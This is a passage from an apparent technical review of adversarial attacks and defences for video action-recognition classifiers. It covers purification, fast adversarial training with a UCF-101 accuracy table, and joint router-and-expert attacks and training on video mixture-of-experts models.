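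VideoPure reports better protection than earlier methods against image attacks, video attacks, attacks designed for randomised defences and attacks on diffusion models. Its conclusion does not address sparse attacks separately. Purification requires running a generative model on every video before classification, which takes much more computation than reordering frames. Plinskiy and colleagues include VideoPure in their software, but their published defence table has no results for it.

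### Training on attacked videos

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. At each training step, the defender attacks the current model and then trains it to label the attacked clip correctly:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|E\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J_\theta(x+E,\,y)$$

Computing a multi-step attack for every batch of training videos is slow, so *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single step. To make up for the weaker attack, the method separates each clip into a blurred version and its fine detail, shifts the detail by several frames and recombines the two. This discourages the model from relying on fine detail, where perturbations tend to concentrate. The method also trains the model to give similar predictions for mildly and heavily altered versions of a clip.

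The models were trained with perturbations of up to 8 grey levels on every frame. The table gives their accuracy on UCF-101. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks, limited here to 10 grey levels. The last two attacks, the 2018 l2,1 attack and an iterative attack that ranks frames by saliency, are sparse.

| Model and training | Clean | AutoAttack | l2,1 attack | Frame saliency | Training time |
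|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, ordinary | 51.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 12.5% | not given |
| 3D ResNet-18, PGD | 42.5% | 30.4% | 29.6% | 35.8% | 102 min |
| 3D ResNet-18, new method | 44.5% | 35.7% | 34.2% | 37.8% | 40 min |
| Video Swin, ordinary | 59.9% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 20.7% | not given |
| Video Swin, PGD | 40.2% | 27.1% | 24.1% | 31.2% | 372 min |
| Video Swin, new method | 61.7% | 46.2% | 42.8% | 36.3% | 115 min |

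Training against dense perturbations also helped against sparse ones, so a defender may not need to predict which frames an attacker will choose. The new method took about a third as long as PGD training. Its claimed speed gain of nearly 490% is relative to a slower method.

On HMDB-51, the PGD-trained 3D ResNet-18 labelled 15.7% of clean videos correctly but 26.4% of videos attacked with PGD, which is hard to explain. An attacker can always leave a video unchanged, so a working attack should never raise accuracy. Either the attack was not working properly or the clean and attacked tests differed in some other way. The undefended models were weak, with 51% to 60% accuracy on clean UCF-101 videos, whereas Thakur and Li's target network reached 91%.

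Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, studied models in which a small router sends each clip to one of four expert networks. An attacker can target the router as well as the experts. Their joint attack steers the clip towards the expert to which the router gives the lowest score, and also pushes the whole model towards a wrong answer. With perturbations limited to 8 grey levels, PGD reduced the accuracy of a model with standard adversarial training to 19.2%, and the joint attack reduced it to 6.2%.

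The researchers then trained the router, the weak experts and the whole model in turn during each pass through the data. Accuracy rose to 36.4% under PGD and 34.0% under the joint attack, with 54.3% on clean videos. Classifying a clip took 1.83 billion operations, compared with 4.79 billion for a conventional dense model, but these figures don't include the computation for the extra training stages. The attacks adjust their step size for each frame, but none in the main results limits the number of frames changed. The training has not yet been tested as a defence against one-frame attacks on a mixture-of-experts model.
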